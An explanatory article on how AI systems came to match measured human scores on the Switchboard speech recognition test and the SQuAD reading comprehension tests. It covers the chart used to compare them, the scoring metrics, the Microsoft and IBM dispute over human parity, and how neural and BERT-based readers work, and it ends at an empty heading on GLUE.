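# How long AI took to match human scores in speech recognition and reading comprehension

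## The comparison and the chart it comes from

Speech recognition converts recorded speech into written words. Reading comprehension, in computer science, means answering questions about a passage of text. Researchers track progress in both with standard tests, which they also give to people for comparison. Machines took about fifteen years to match the human score on Switchboard, the main test of conversational speech recognition. They took under two years on SQuAD, a widely used test of reading comprehension, and on GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks.

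Readers usually see these figures in a chart. The first version appeared on the first page of *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which describes a web platform where people write test questions that a chosen AI system gets wrong and another person gets right. Kiela and colleagues, several of them at Facebook AI Research, built the platform because they thought fixed tests were becoming obsolete too fast, and the chart shows how fast. On the same page, they warned against taking the scores for a human-like command of language.

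### Reading the chart

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI* (Kiela, 2022) describes the classic arrangement, in which developers train a system on one set of examples and score it on another, the test set. The system has not seen the test items before, but they come from the same pool as the training examples.

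The chart plots machine scores over time, with one line for each benchmark. Each line begins at the starting baseline, which is the best machine score in the paper that introduced the benchmark, and climbs as researchers publish better results. A horizontal line marks the human baseline, the score that a particular group of people obtained on the benchmark under particular conditions. The two lines meet at the passing date, when the best published machine score first equalled or exceeded the human baseline.

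The 2021 caption puts the starting baseline at minus one and the human baseline at zero. Two years later, in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a post for Contextual AI, Kiela and three co-authors explained that they divide each score's distance from the human baseline by the size of the original gap. Every line therefore rises the same distance to reach the human baseline, which makes the differences in slope stand out. Switchboard's line is long and shallow, while the lines for SQuAD and GLUE rise steeply within a short period in the late 2010s.

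GLUE makes a convenient example because its numbers are simple. The average machine score was 70.0 when the benchmark came out in April 2018. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured people at 87.1, which left machines 17.1 points to cover. On 24 May 2019 the best system stood at 83.9, or about four-fifths of the way up, and the passing date was still to come. (Kiela and colleagues wrote that GLUE "saturated within a year", which on these figures is slightly early.)

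Saturation here means that top scores on a benchmark are so high that it no longer separates one system from another. The chart uses the term more loosely, for benchmarks on which machines are starting to overtake people, and the two events can happen at quite different times. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, the best system on SQuAD passed the human score of 91.22 in September 2018, and the top score rose to 95.38 in 2020. The test could therefore still separate better systems from worse ones for two years after the human score was passed.

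Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, studied 3,765 benchmarks in image processing and language and found that a large fraction also came close to saturation quickly. This has continued in more recent years. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the AI Index covering 2025, describes tests that their designers meant to stay hard for years but that systems saturated in months.

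### Which test stands for which ability

The 2021 caption refers only to popular benchmarks. The ability names that many readers now see on the lines come from Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on long-run global trends. Its *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* uses Switchboard for speech recognition, SQuAD for reading comprehension, GLUE for language understanding, MNIST for handwriting recognition and ImageNet for image recognition.

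The labels are much broader than the tests. Switchboard is a collection of recorded American telephone calls. The relevant part is a test that NIST, the US standards institute, ran in 2000, in which strangers discuss a set topic. A system can get a perfect score by writing down the words, without responding to anything, although Our World in Data describes the benchmark as covering the ability to "process and respond to spoken language".

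The original version of SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), SQuAD 1.1, has about 100,000 questions on passages from Wikipedia. Each answer is an unbroken run of words in the passage, which the system must pick out itself. The AI Index mistakenly calls the questions multiple-choice, but the system gets no list of options. SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, adds over 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer. The chart gives it a separate line, and plain "SQuAD" here always means version 1.1. Kiela and colleagues, who borrowed the SQuAD format for one of their own tasks, did not consider SQuAD representative even of question answering from a given text, let alone of reading.

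GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, is the broadest of the three. It averages results from nine tasks, including judging whether a sentence is positive or negative and whether one sentence follows from another. The average can hide gaps on individual tasks. Nangia and Bowman found that in May 2019 the overall gap between people and the best system was down to 3.2 points, but people were still clearly ahead on six of the nine tasks.

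### How the tests turn answers into scores

Researchers measure speech recognition by word error rate, or WER. A scoring program lines up the machine's text with a reference transcript, which counts as correct, and finds the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one into the other. The WER is that number divided by the number of words in the reference. For example, if the reference is "please call me back when you get home this evening" and the machine writes "please call me when you get home the evening", it has dropped "back" and replaced "this" with "the". Two errors in ten words give a WER of 20 per cent. Because inserted words also count as errors, a system that adds many spurious words can score above 100 per cent.

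Switchboard results are error rates, where lower is better, so the chart inverts the Switchboard scale to make its line rise like the others. The 5.1 per cent rate that Microsoft announced in 2017 meant roughly one error in every twenty words.

SQuAD has two scores for reading comprehension. Exact match, or EM, is the share of answers identical to one of the accepted answers. If the accepted answer is "Marie Curie" and the system gives "physicist Marie Curie", it gets no credit, even though the answer is reasonable. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. In this example, two of the system's three words are in the accepted answer, so precision is 2/3, and the system gives both of the accepted words, so recall is 2/2. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which is 0.8 here. The benchmark's F1 is the average over all questions, and it is never lower than EM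 because partial credit can only add to the total.

The choice between these two scores moves the passing date by several months. Systems from Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba overtook the human score in January 2018, as *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018) reported at the time. They did so on exact match. On F1, the AI Index puts the date at September 2018 and counts 25 months from August 2016. So "under two years" is right for SQuAD on exact match and slightly too short on F1. The difference barely affects the contrast with speech recognition, which took over a decade longer on either score, but anyone who quotes the shorter figure should know which score it is based on.

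### The chart since 2021

Max Roser brought the chart to a much wider audience in December 2022 with Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022). The only substantive change in his version is that each line starts at minus 100 instead of minus one. The article defines the crossing point as where a system scored more points in a test than the people who took the same test. The World Economic Forum's *How has AI developed over the years and what's next?* (2022) reprinted the piece that month, with the chart covering five abilities.

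By 2023 Kiela and his colleagues were calling their own plot "hopelessly outdated" in a Contextual AI post. They added newer and harder benchmarks with help from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. One was SuperGLUE, which researchers had designed as a longer-lasting replacement for GLUE but which machines passed even sooner. The curves were slightly less steep on the harder tests that came next, according to the post. People who present the chart as evidence of ever-faster progress tend to leave this out.

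In August of that year, TIME magazine published a version in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023). The article opens by saying that AI can now recognise images and speech better than humans. This claim is much stronger than Roser's wording, and a score on telephone calls between American strangers cannot support it.

Others have redrawn the same data. Voronoi's *AI vs. Humans* puts the starting baseline at 0 per cent and the human score at 100, so a reader could easily mistake the height of a line for a test score. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes Switchboard, SQuAD and GLUE in its figure of benchmark progress, with a note that some of the early results came from systems that were not general-purpose. The note is especially relevant to Switchboard, because the programs behind those results could do little besides transcribe speech.

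The dataset behind the current chart, Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), covers twelve abilities from 1998 to 2023. For the eleven years up to 2008, it has scores from only four years (1998, 2002, 2003 and 2006), across all the benchmarks together. There are thus far fewer data points for the period of slow progress, which is mostly in speech recognition, than for the period of fast progress. Our World in Data still had the page up in December 2026, with an update due the next month.

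The claim has also changed as it has been repeated. Kiela and colleagues wrote in 2021 that passing human scores used to take "decades" and now takes a few years. That overstates their own evidence on speech, where the line begins no earlier than 1998 and reaches the human score by 2017, a span of at most nineteen years. Roser wrote that it took more than a decade for handwriting and speech but only a few years for later tests. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up paper that Kiela co-wrote, gave several years for MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet and about a year for SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE. The figures "about fifteen years" and "under two" are more exact than any of these and come from dating the scores on each test.

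The time AI took to match human scores depends on the start date chosen, and even a single test can have more than one possible start date. Thrush and colleagues trace Switchboard to a 1992 paper that described the recordings, but the NIST test dates from 2000. For SQuAD, the AI Index starts in August 2016 with an F1 of 67.75, which was already better than the baseline in the original paper. Roser suggested in an endnote that researchers could have begun testing language understanding much earlier than they did, which would make its progress look much slower on the chart.

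The horizontal line marking the human score also depends on who took the test. For GLUE, the people were non-experts who learned each task from a short set of instructions and 20 examples, and Nangia and Bowman called the result a conservative estimate. For Switchboard, Microsoft's announcement mentions earlier research in which people agreed more closely on the exact words spoken when they took more care, so the human error rate depends partly on how hard they tried. It is unclear whether a more careful group would have moved the passing date by months or by years. It is also unclear how much of listening and reading a machine has matched if it does as well as careful people at writing down a phone call or picking a phrase out of a Wikipedia passage.

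## How speech recognition reached the measured human error rate on Switchboard

Texas Instruments recorded the Switchboard calls in 1990 and 1991 with funding from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (Godfrey and Holliman, 1993) reports about 260 hours of speech from some 2,400 calls among 543 people across the United States. When a participant called in, a computer played recorded prompts, dialled another participant, announced one of about 70 topics and recorded the two voices on separate channels. No two people talked to each other more than once, and nobody got the same topic twice.

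NIST (2000) ran the test later, in March 2000, and released the first English results on 5 April. The test has 20 previously unreleased Switchboard calls and 20 calls from CallHome, according to *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Transcripts*, a catalogue entry from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the recordings. Most people in the CallHome collection called family or close friends and talked for up to half an hour about whatever they liked, according to ISLRN's *CALLHOME American English Second Edition*.

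Both parts of the test are small. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists 2.1 hours and 21,400 words for Switchboard, and 1.6 hours and 21,600 words for CallHome, with 40 speakers in each. By 2016, developers were competing over differences of around a tenth of a percentage point, or about 21 words on Switchboard.

### Why conversation is harder than reading aloud

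Speech researchers tackled a series of tasks, each harder for machines than the last, before they took on conversation. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo et al., 2016) lists these earlier tasks: commands with a small vocabulary and a fixed grammar, then people reading the Wall Street Journal aloud, then broadcast news. Telephone conversation was especially hard.

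People on the telephone plan their sentences as they talk, unlike someone reading a newspaper aloud, so they hesitate, abandon sentences and correct themselves. A caller might say "I was, we were going to, um, drive up on Friday", and a correct transcript has to include the abandoned "I was". Under NIST's scoring rules, a system can leave out words like "um", but transcribing "um" as another word still counts as an error.

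People also pronounce words less fully in conversation. "Did you" becomes "didja", and "and" or "of" may shrink to a short murmur. ISIP, a speech research institute at Mississippi State University, also mentions the difficulty of variable speaking rates, dialects, line noise, echo and the narrow range of frequencies that a telephone line carries. Much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies above that range.

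According to OpenSLR, a website that hosts speech data, the first Switchboard transcripts had error rates above 10 per cent and were least accurate on hard-to-recognise words, such as those of one syllable. A system trained on these transcripts would learn some of the mistakes. ISIP corrected the transcripts by hand in the late 1990s and found that adapting existing models to the corrected data lowered the models' error rate by about two percentage points.

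### How the older systems worked

Until about 2010, the leading systems shared a design that turned sound into words in several steps. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) traces this design back to the 1970s.

The system first cut the recording into overlapping windows about 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. For each window, it measured the sound's energy at different frequencies and summarized the measurements as a short list of numbers.

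An acoustic model then estimated how well each list fitted each possible speech sound. Yu, Seide and Li (2012) describe the usual form in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. A hidden Markov model represented each basic sound, or phoneme, as a chain of three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. The system could stay in a state for several windows, so it could match both slow and fast speech. Each state had a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves describing the measurements typical of that state. Because a phoneme sounds different next to different neighbours, developers built a separate chain for each combination of neighbours and let rare combinations share states with similar ones.

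A pronunciation dictionary linked phonemes to words. IBM's 2015 dictionary had 30,500 words and 32,900 pronunciations, barely more than one per word. The acoustic model therefore had to handle most of the variation in casual speech.

The last component was a language model, which estimated how likely a sequence of words was without using the audio. The standard type, an n-gram model, predicted each word from the two or three before it, using counts from a large body of text.

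The system searched for the best transcript with all these parts at once. If X stands for the measurements and W for a sequence of words, it looked for the W that made this product largest:

P(X | W) × P(W)

The first factor, from the acoustic model and the dictionary, is the probability of the measurements if the speaker said W. The second, from the language model, is the probability of W itself. "I have two kids" and "I have to kids" sound the same, so the first factor cannot separate them, but the second is higher for "I have two kids" because "two kids" is far more common than "to kids" in ordinary text. There are too many possible word sequences to check one by one, so the search dropped partial transcripts once their scores fell well below the best.

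### Slow progress to about 15 per cent

Error rates on Switchboard were at first close to 70 per cent. A 1995 paper, quoted in *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) on the linguistics blog Language Log, reported a rate of about 50 per cent, achieved with more complex models, more training data and special handling of short words. An IBM system had an error rate of 43 per cent the same year, according to Saon and colleagues. In a NIST evaluation in autumn 1997, six groups had error rates between 35.1 and 42.5 per cent on a second Switchboard collection and between 53.7 and 58.2 per cent on CallHome, according to ISIP's compilation of the results. These figures come from different recordings, so they are only a rough guide to the pace of improvement.

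Cambridge University's system had an error rate of 19.3 per cent on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test, which its team put down to "careful engineering". Much of the engineering in these years fitted the same basic design more closely to the data. For example, researchers learned to correct for the length of a speaker's vocal tract and to train models to separate the right transcript from plausible wrong ones. IBM reached 15.2 per cent in a 2004 evaluation, on a newer test set.

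Progress then stalled in the mid-2000s at an error rate of around 15 per cent, according to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017).

### What neural networks replaced

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer below, giving more weight to some than to others, and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Speech researchers had tried such networks in the early 1990s, but with only one or two hidden layers (the layers between input and output). The idea fell out of favour. Athanassios Protopapas, commenting on the Language Log post, recalled almost being laughed out of the room when he suggested neural networks in a 1996 job interview at BBN, one of the leading speech groups.

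The breakthrough on Switchboard came from Microsoft in 2011. In an earlier paper with the same title as the 2012 one, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network but kept the hidden Markov models, the dictionary, the language model and the search. The network had seven hidden layers. It took in several consecutive windows of sound and estimated the probability of each of 9,304 states. The developers still had to train an old-style system first, to label each window of the training recordings with the correct state.

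On part of NIST's 2003 test, the error rate fell from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent, a reduction of a third. Yu and colleagues later reported that it fell from 23.6 to 16.1 per cent on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test. Both comparisons were between the network and an older system trained on the same 309 hours of speech, and both systems made a single pass through the recordings without adjusting to individual speakers.

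Depth mattered a great deal, since a network with the same number of adjustable weights but only one hidden layer had an error rate five percentage points higher. Yu and colleagues also credited cheap graphics processors, which made it practical to train such large networks, and a new method for setting the initial weights. They found, however, that a simpler method could replace the new one.

The score of 16.1 per cent was important because such a simple system had achieved it, even though it did not improve on the plateau. The group's best older system had needed over six times as much training speech and several passes with speaker adjustment to reach 17.1 per cent. The group could still add those refinements to the new design. Seide (2013) reported in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* that by 2013 neural networks had cut errors on Switchboard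 by over 40 per cent compared with Gaussian mixtures, and called this "arguably the largest gain" from any single technology in the field.

Several groups soon had error rates of 12 to 14 per cent with fairly simple systems, and IBM reached 10.4 per cent in 2014. In 2015, Saon and colleagues at IBM reached 8.0 per cent on Switchboard and 14.1 per cent on CallHome. They trained on 1,975 hours of calls, of which 1,698 came from Fisher, a later collection in which strangers also discussed set topics. Two kinds of neural network, trained jointly, brought the Switchboard error rate to 9.3 per cent, and better language models lowered it to 8.0. The team expected machines to reach human accuracy "within the next decade". Microsoft announced about a year and a half later that machines had reached it.

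### Microsoft's 2016 system

IBM lowered its own record error rate to 6.6 per cent in 2016. That September, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported 6.2 per cent in *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System*. A month later, they described an enlarged version of the system that reached 5.8 per cent.

Microsoft trained its acoustic models on about 2,000 hours of transcribed calls, mostly from Switchboard and Fisher. Three of the models were convolutional networks, a type researchers had developed largely for images. These treat the measurements as a picture, with time along one side and frequency along the other, and slide small filters across it, so they can detect a pattern even if it shifts slightly. The others were recurrent networks, which work through a recording in order and carry information from one window to the next. Microsoft's recurrent networks processed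 each stretch of speech both forwards and backwards. Every network also received 100 numbers that summarised the speaker's voice.

The networks still estimated probabilities for the states of hidden Markov models, as in 2011, and the system still had a dictionary and a first-pass n-gram model. The old design was much improved, and it used neural networks in the two places where they helped most.

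The system also used neural networks in its language model. An n-gram model considers only a few preceding words, whereas a recurrent model can use everything earlier in the utterance. Running a recurrent model throughout the search would have been very slow, so the system first produced up to 500 candidate transcripts for each utterance without one. It then rescored them with a larger n-gram model and several neural models, some of which read the words in reverse. The developers trained the neural models on transcripts of calls and on conversational text from the web.

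Rescoring with the strongest neural language models cut the best single convolutional network's error rate to 6.6 per cent, from 8.6 per cent with an n-gram model alone. If the system had always picked the best of the 500 candidate transcripts, that network's error rate would have been 2.7 per cent, so most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong candidate.

The last step was to combine the systems. For each utterance, the software lined up the candidate transcripts from the different acoustic models so that competing words fell into the same slot, then chose the word with the most total support in each slot. This helps when the models make different mistakes. If one model outputs "is" and the others output "was", the combined transcript has "was". The developers chose which models to include using a separate set of calls from 2002, not the test set.

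Before they were combined, the systems in Microsoft's results had Switchboard error rates of 6.4 to 7.7 per cent. The 7.7 per cent system was trained on only 300 hours of speech, and the same network trained on the full 2,000 hours scored 6.6 per cent. The 6.4 per cent system was already a fusion of two networks. Individual networks trained on the full data ranged from 6.6 to 7.1 per cent. Combining four recurrent networks gave 6.0 per cent, and adding the convolutional ones gave 5.8 per cent.

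The neural language models reduced the error rate more than the combination did. With only n-gram language models, the full combination had an error rate of 7.3 per cent, well above any human error rate that Microsoft or IBM measured.

Xconomy's *The Journey to a Machine That Transcribes Speech as Well as Humans*, based on an interview with Microsoft's Xuedong Huang, says the team spent over a year on the Switchboard task with practically unlimited computing power. The finished system could not transcribe speech in real time.

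### The parity claim and IBM's reply

Xiong and colleagues claimed human parity on both parts of the NIST test. They reported error rates of 5.8 per cent on Switchboard and 11.0 per cent on CallHome for their system, against 5.9 and 11.3 per cent for professional transcribers Microsoft used for its routine work.

On Switchboard, the system made about 21 fewer errors than the transcribers in 21,400 words. Microsoft's researchers wrote the next year that the two rates were not statistically different, so the result supports a claim that the system matched the transcribers, but not that it beat them. The system's 5.8 per cent figure comes from a February 2017 revision of the report. That August, Microsoft said the 2016 system had reached 5.9 per cent, the same as the human rate.

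The result surprised people who knew the field. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum commented on the Language Log post that in the 1980s he had expected machines to need forty or fifty years to transcribe connected speech, and had thought they would have to analyse grammar and meaning to do it. Huang, who had announced the result, replied that he had not believed the team could reach parity that year.

In March 2017, IBM researchers disputed the claim in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). They reported lower machine error rates than Microsoft's, 5.5 per cent on Switchboard and 10.3 per cent on CallHome, but argued that humans still did better. They had commissioned their own transcripts from a team that worked more slowly and checked the results. The best transcriber's error rate was 5.1 per cent on Switchboard and 6.8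 per cent on CallHome.

The two companies' human scores are fairly close on Switchboard but far apart on CallHome. By IBM's measure, its system was within half a point of the best transcriber on Switchboard's calls between strangers and 3.5 points behind on CallHome's calls between friends and relatives. Saon and colleagues thought that machines could reach parity on Switchboard but called it "a distant dream" on CallHome. They explained that CallHome speech is more casual and that almost all the training calls were between strangers.

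IBM also objected that the Switchboard scores made machines look better than they were, because most of the test speakers also appeared in the training data. To check that its progress was real, IBM tested the system on four other NIST sets that had been out of use for over a decade. Error rates on these were between 7.1 and 8.3 per cent, and IBM considered the average over all six sets, about 8 per cent, more realistic than 5.5 per cent. I think this is the stronger of IBM's two objections, because it does not depend on how carefully anyone transcribed the speech.

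### The record after March 2017

Microsoft matched IBM's stricter human figure in August 2017, when Xiong and colleagues reported an error rate of 5.1 per cent on Switchboard. They had added another type of acoustic model, enlarged the vocabulary from 30,500 to 165,000 words and given the language model all of the preceding conversation, including the other speaker's words. The 2016 system had often mistaken "uh", which signals that a speaker wants to continue, for "uh-huh", which tells the other person to go on. Finally, they reduced the error rate from 5.2 to 5.1 per cent by penalising transcripts with many acknowledgements like "uh-huh". The team left CallHome for future work, so they did not test IBM's point about casual speech.

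In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) reported error rates of 4.3 per cent on Switchboard and 6.8 per cent on CallHome. The CallHome rate equalled that of IBM's best transcriber. Their networks went directly from sound to pieces of written words, without the hidden Markov models and pronunciation dictionaries of older systems. The record score came from combining four networks with separate language models, but a single network reached 4.7 per cent on Switchboard, and a combination trained on only 300 hours of speech reached 5.0 per cent. Tüske and colleagues were cautious about the comparison with people because they had tuned some settings on the test itself and thought the measured human error rate might be too high.

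The passing date therefore depends on both the part of the test and the human baseline:

| Part of the test | Human baseline | Machine score | Passing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 5.9% (Microsoft) | 5.8% | October 2016 |
| Switchboard | 5.1% (IBM) | 5.1% | August 2017 |
| CallHome | 11.3% (Microsoft) | 11.0% | October 2016 |
| CallHome | 6.8% (IBM) | 6.8% | May 2021 |

From March 2000, speech recognition took 16.5 to 17.5 years to match the measured human error rate on Switchboard, so "about fifteen" is a little low. On CallHome, matching the stricter baseline took 21 years.

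By the end, much of the measured error came from mistakes in the reference transcript. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues hired a linguist to check the transcript and rescored the output of IBM's 2021 system. Most of their corrections undid an automatic step that had split every contraction, such as "I'm", into separate words. Under newer NIST spelling rules, the corrections lowered the system's error rate from 4.39 to 2.72 per cent. Further changes to the scoring, such as ignoring "uh-huh", lowered it to 2.3 per cent. That figure is not comparable with the older human scores, but the best of four paid transcription services had an error rate of 4.3 per cent under the revised rules.

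## How machines passed the reading and language understanding tests

In June 2016, four months before Microsoft claimed human parity on Switchboard, researchers at Stanford University released SQuAD. Existing reading tests were either too small or too artificial. MCTest, a set of children's-style stories, had only 2,640 questions written by people, too few to train a modern system. A set based on CNN and Daily Mail articles had 1.4 million questions, but a program had made them by blanking out names in summaries. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) wanted to provide enough questions written by people to train a system.

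### The design of SQuAD 1.1

The researchers started with the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles that ranked highest on PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page. They drew 536 of these at random and threw out every paragraph under 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs. Then they paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, $9 an hour to write questions. A worker spent about four minutes on each paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each. The researchers encouraged workers to ask hard questions in their own words and disabled copying and pasting from the paragraph.

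This produced 107,785 questions. The researchers put 80 per cent of the articles in a training set, 10 per cent in a development set for checking systems while teams build them, and 10 per cent in a test set. Stanford keeps the test set secret and runs each team's program on it. Other workers gave at least two more answers to every development and test question, and a system gets credit for matching any of the answers.

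One passage describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A reader has to find the right sentence and see that "under" here indicates a cause. A system also has to decide where the answer begins and ends. A passage of n words contains n(n+1)/2 unbroken runs of words, so a 120-word passage has 7,260 possible answers.

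Most questions could be answered from one sentence of the passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 of them by hand and found that 13.6 per cent required combining several sentences. Rewording was much more common. In 64.1 per cent, the question had a different grammatical structure from the sentence with the answer, and in 33.3 per cent it used a synonym for an important word.

The baseline program used logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted pieces of evidence and turns the total into a probability. It considered only phrases that a grammar parser had picked out, which excluded nearly a quarter of the correct answers. It judged these phrases using 180 million features, such as how many words the surrounding sentence shared with the question, or whether the question contained "cause" and "under" appeared next to the phrase.

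This program scored 51.0 on F1 and 40.4 on exact match. It picked the right sentence 79.3 per cent of the time, so its main difficulty was finding the exact words within the sentence. Its F1 on the training questions was much higher, at 91.7, because it had overfitted to particular word combinations.

### How attention-based readers find an answer

Neural networks beat this baseline within months. The early ones combined recurrent networks, which Microsoft also used in its speech system, with a technique called attention. Most of them worked roughly as follows.

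The system represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. A recurrent network processes the passage and the question, usually in both directions, and adjusts each word's vector to fit its context, so "fall" in a passage about rain gets a different vector from "fall" in a passage about the seasons.

Attention then matches the two texts. For every passage word i and question word j, the system calculates a score s(i, j) for how well their vectors match. It turns the scores for each passage word into weights that add up to one:

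a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the question words. The system averages the question's vectors using these weights and attaches the result to the passage word. In the precipitation example, "falls" would give most of its weight to "fall", and a well-trained system might link "under" to "causes". Another recurrent network then processes the passage and spreads this information to nearby words, including "gravity".

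Finally, the system gives each passage word a probability of being the first word of the answer and another of being the last. It picks the run of words with the largest product of its first word's probability of being first and its last word's probability of being last. Suppose "gravity" has a 0.7 probability of being the first word and a 0.9 probability of being the last, while "under" has a 0.2 probability of being the first. Then "gravity" scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and "under gravity" scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the system answers "gravity". Training raises the probabilities of the correct first and last words.

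Marking only the start and end of the answer worked better than choosing its words one at a time. A team at Singapore Management University submitted both versions on 27 August 2016, according to the leaderboard on Stanford University's *Stanford Question Answering Dataset* page. The version that marked the start and end had an F1 score of 70.695, and the other had 67.748.

By 1 November 2016, a system from Salesforce had reached an F1 score of 80.383. In under five months, machines had covered almost three-quarters of the distance from the starting baseline to the human score of 91.221. The rest took almost 23 more months. Rajpurkar and colleagues had correctly predicted that the remaining gap would be harder to close.

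Some of the later gains came from pretraining, which means training a model on large amounts of general text before adapting it to a task. In September 2017, a reading system from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle scored 72.139 on exact match and 81.048 on F1 on the SQuAD test. In November the institute submitted a version with ELMo, a pretrained recurrent network that supplies word vectors adjusted to each word's context, and the scores rose to 78.580 and 85.833. The questions were the same, so the system had evidently benefited from text unrelated to the test.

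### Two passing dates for SQuAD 1.1

The human baseline on the leaderboard is 82.304 for exact match and 91.221 for F1. Microsoft Research Asia passed the human exact-match score on 3 January 2018 with 82.650, and Alibaba followed on 5 January with 82.440. Both entries are still on the leaderboard, far below the current leaders. A joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese speech company iFLYTEK was the third group to pass the human score, with 82.482 on 22 January.

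Alibaba nevertheless presented its result as a first. *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on Alizila, the company's own news site, dates the result to 11 January, which would put it even further behind Microsoft. The margins over the human score were also tiny. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) described Alibaba's model as answering more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset. The test set is about a tenth of that, so Microsoft beat the human score by roughly 35 questions and Alibaba by about 14.

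Both systems were ensembles, which combine the answers of several trained networks. The single-network version of Microsoft's system scored 79.901, well below the human baseline, but by 9 May a single model from the Chinese education company Yuanfudao had scored 82.587.

On F1, Microsoft's January system was still 2.7 points behind people, although both failed to match an accepted answer exactly about equally often (people on 17.7 per cent of questions, the system on 17.35 per cent). When people missed, their answers still earned about half credit on average for shared words, while the system's earned about a third. The system's misses were probably wrong more often, whereas people more often chose a slightly longer or shorter phrase than the accepted one.

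Microsoft Research Asia came very close to the human F1 score on 9 September 2018, with 91.202, and passed it on 26 September with 91.677. On 5 October, Google's BERT reached an F1 of 93.160 with an ensemble and 91.835 with a single model. The ensemble's exact-match score was 87.433, five points above the human score.

Counting from June 2016, AI systems took about 18 months to match the human exact-match score on SQuAD 1.1 and about 27 months to match the human F1 score. Some news reports in January 2018 treated the exact-match result as proof that computers now read better than people. Full Fact (2018), a British fact-checking charity, rejected this claim and quoted the test's creator, who considered even elementary school reading tests harder.

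### How BERT answers a question

BERT is a Transformer, a type of network that uses attention instead of recurrence to connect every word directly to every other. In a recurrent network, information about an early word has to be preserved through many steps to affect a late one. Each Transformer layer replaces every word's vector with a new one, calculated from a weighted mix of the vectors for all the words in the text, and the next layer does the same with the new vectors.

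Google pretrained BERT mainly on a fill-in-the-blank task. Microsoft explains the task in a post about a later model in the same family, using the sentence "a new store opened beside the new mall". The program hides "store" and "mall", and the model has to predict them from the words around them. Nobody needs to write questions or label answers, because the hidden words are the answers. Developers can therefore train on as much text as they can collect and process.

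After pretraining comes fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. For SQuAD, the developers join the question and the passage into one sequence, with a marker at the start and another between the two texts. BERT produces a vector T(i) for each position i. The developers add just two new vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for the end, and give the answer that runs from position i to position j this score:

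S · T(i) + E · T(j), where j is not before i

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. BERT gives the highest-scoring run of words as its answer. Fine-tuning on the SQuAD training questions adjusts S, E and all of BERT's pretrained weights.

This last step is much like the one in the older readers. The big difference is that BERT has no parts built specially for matching questions to passages. Its ordinary attention can match them because they are in the same sequence. Developers could use the same pretrained model for a different kind of test by replacing S and E, which mattered a great deal for GLUE.

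### SQuAD 2.0 and questions without an answer

Every SQuAD 1.1 question has an answer in the passage, so a system can choose the most plausible phrase without checking that the passage answers the question. SQuAD 2.0 penalises this with unanswerable questions, which Stanford University had crowdworkers write to look like answerable ones. On the precipitation passage, a worker might have asked "What slows precipitation as it falls?" A system that always gives an answer might well say "gravity" and would get no credit, because the correct response is to abstain.

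With a small change, BERT can handle unanswerable questions. The system treats the marker at the start of the sequence as the "no answer" choice and scores it like any other answer. If this score exceeds the best phrase's score by more than a set margin, the system abstains. Developers choose the margin using the development questions.

The earliest entries on the leaderboard, dated 30 May 2018, were older reading models that Stanford had modified. The best had an F1 of 66.251, against 89.452 for people. The same design with ELMo, from the Allen Institute, had scored 85.833 on SQuAD 1.1, so the new questions had again opened a wide gap between machines and people. A single model from Microsoft Research Asia reached 77.052 on 13 September, and a single BERT model from Google scored 83.061 on 8 November.

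The Harbin and iFLYTEK laboratory passed the human scores on both SQuAD 2.0 measures on 20 March 2019 with an ensemble built on BERT. The ensemble scored 87.147 on exact match, compared with 86.831 for people, and 89.474 on F1, compared with 89.452. Machines took just under ten months to pass the human scores on SQuAD 2.0, much less than on SQuAD 1.1, the easier test it extended. BERT was available for over half of that time, but it came out only after machines had passed the human scores on SQuAD 1.1.

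### GLUE's nine tasks

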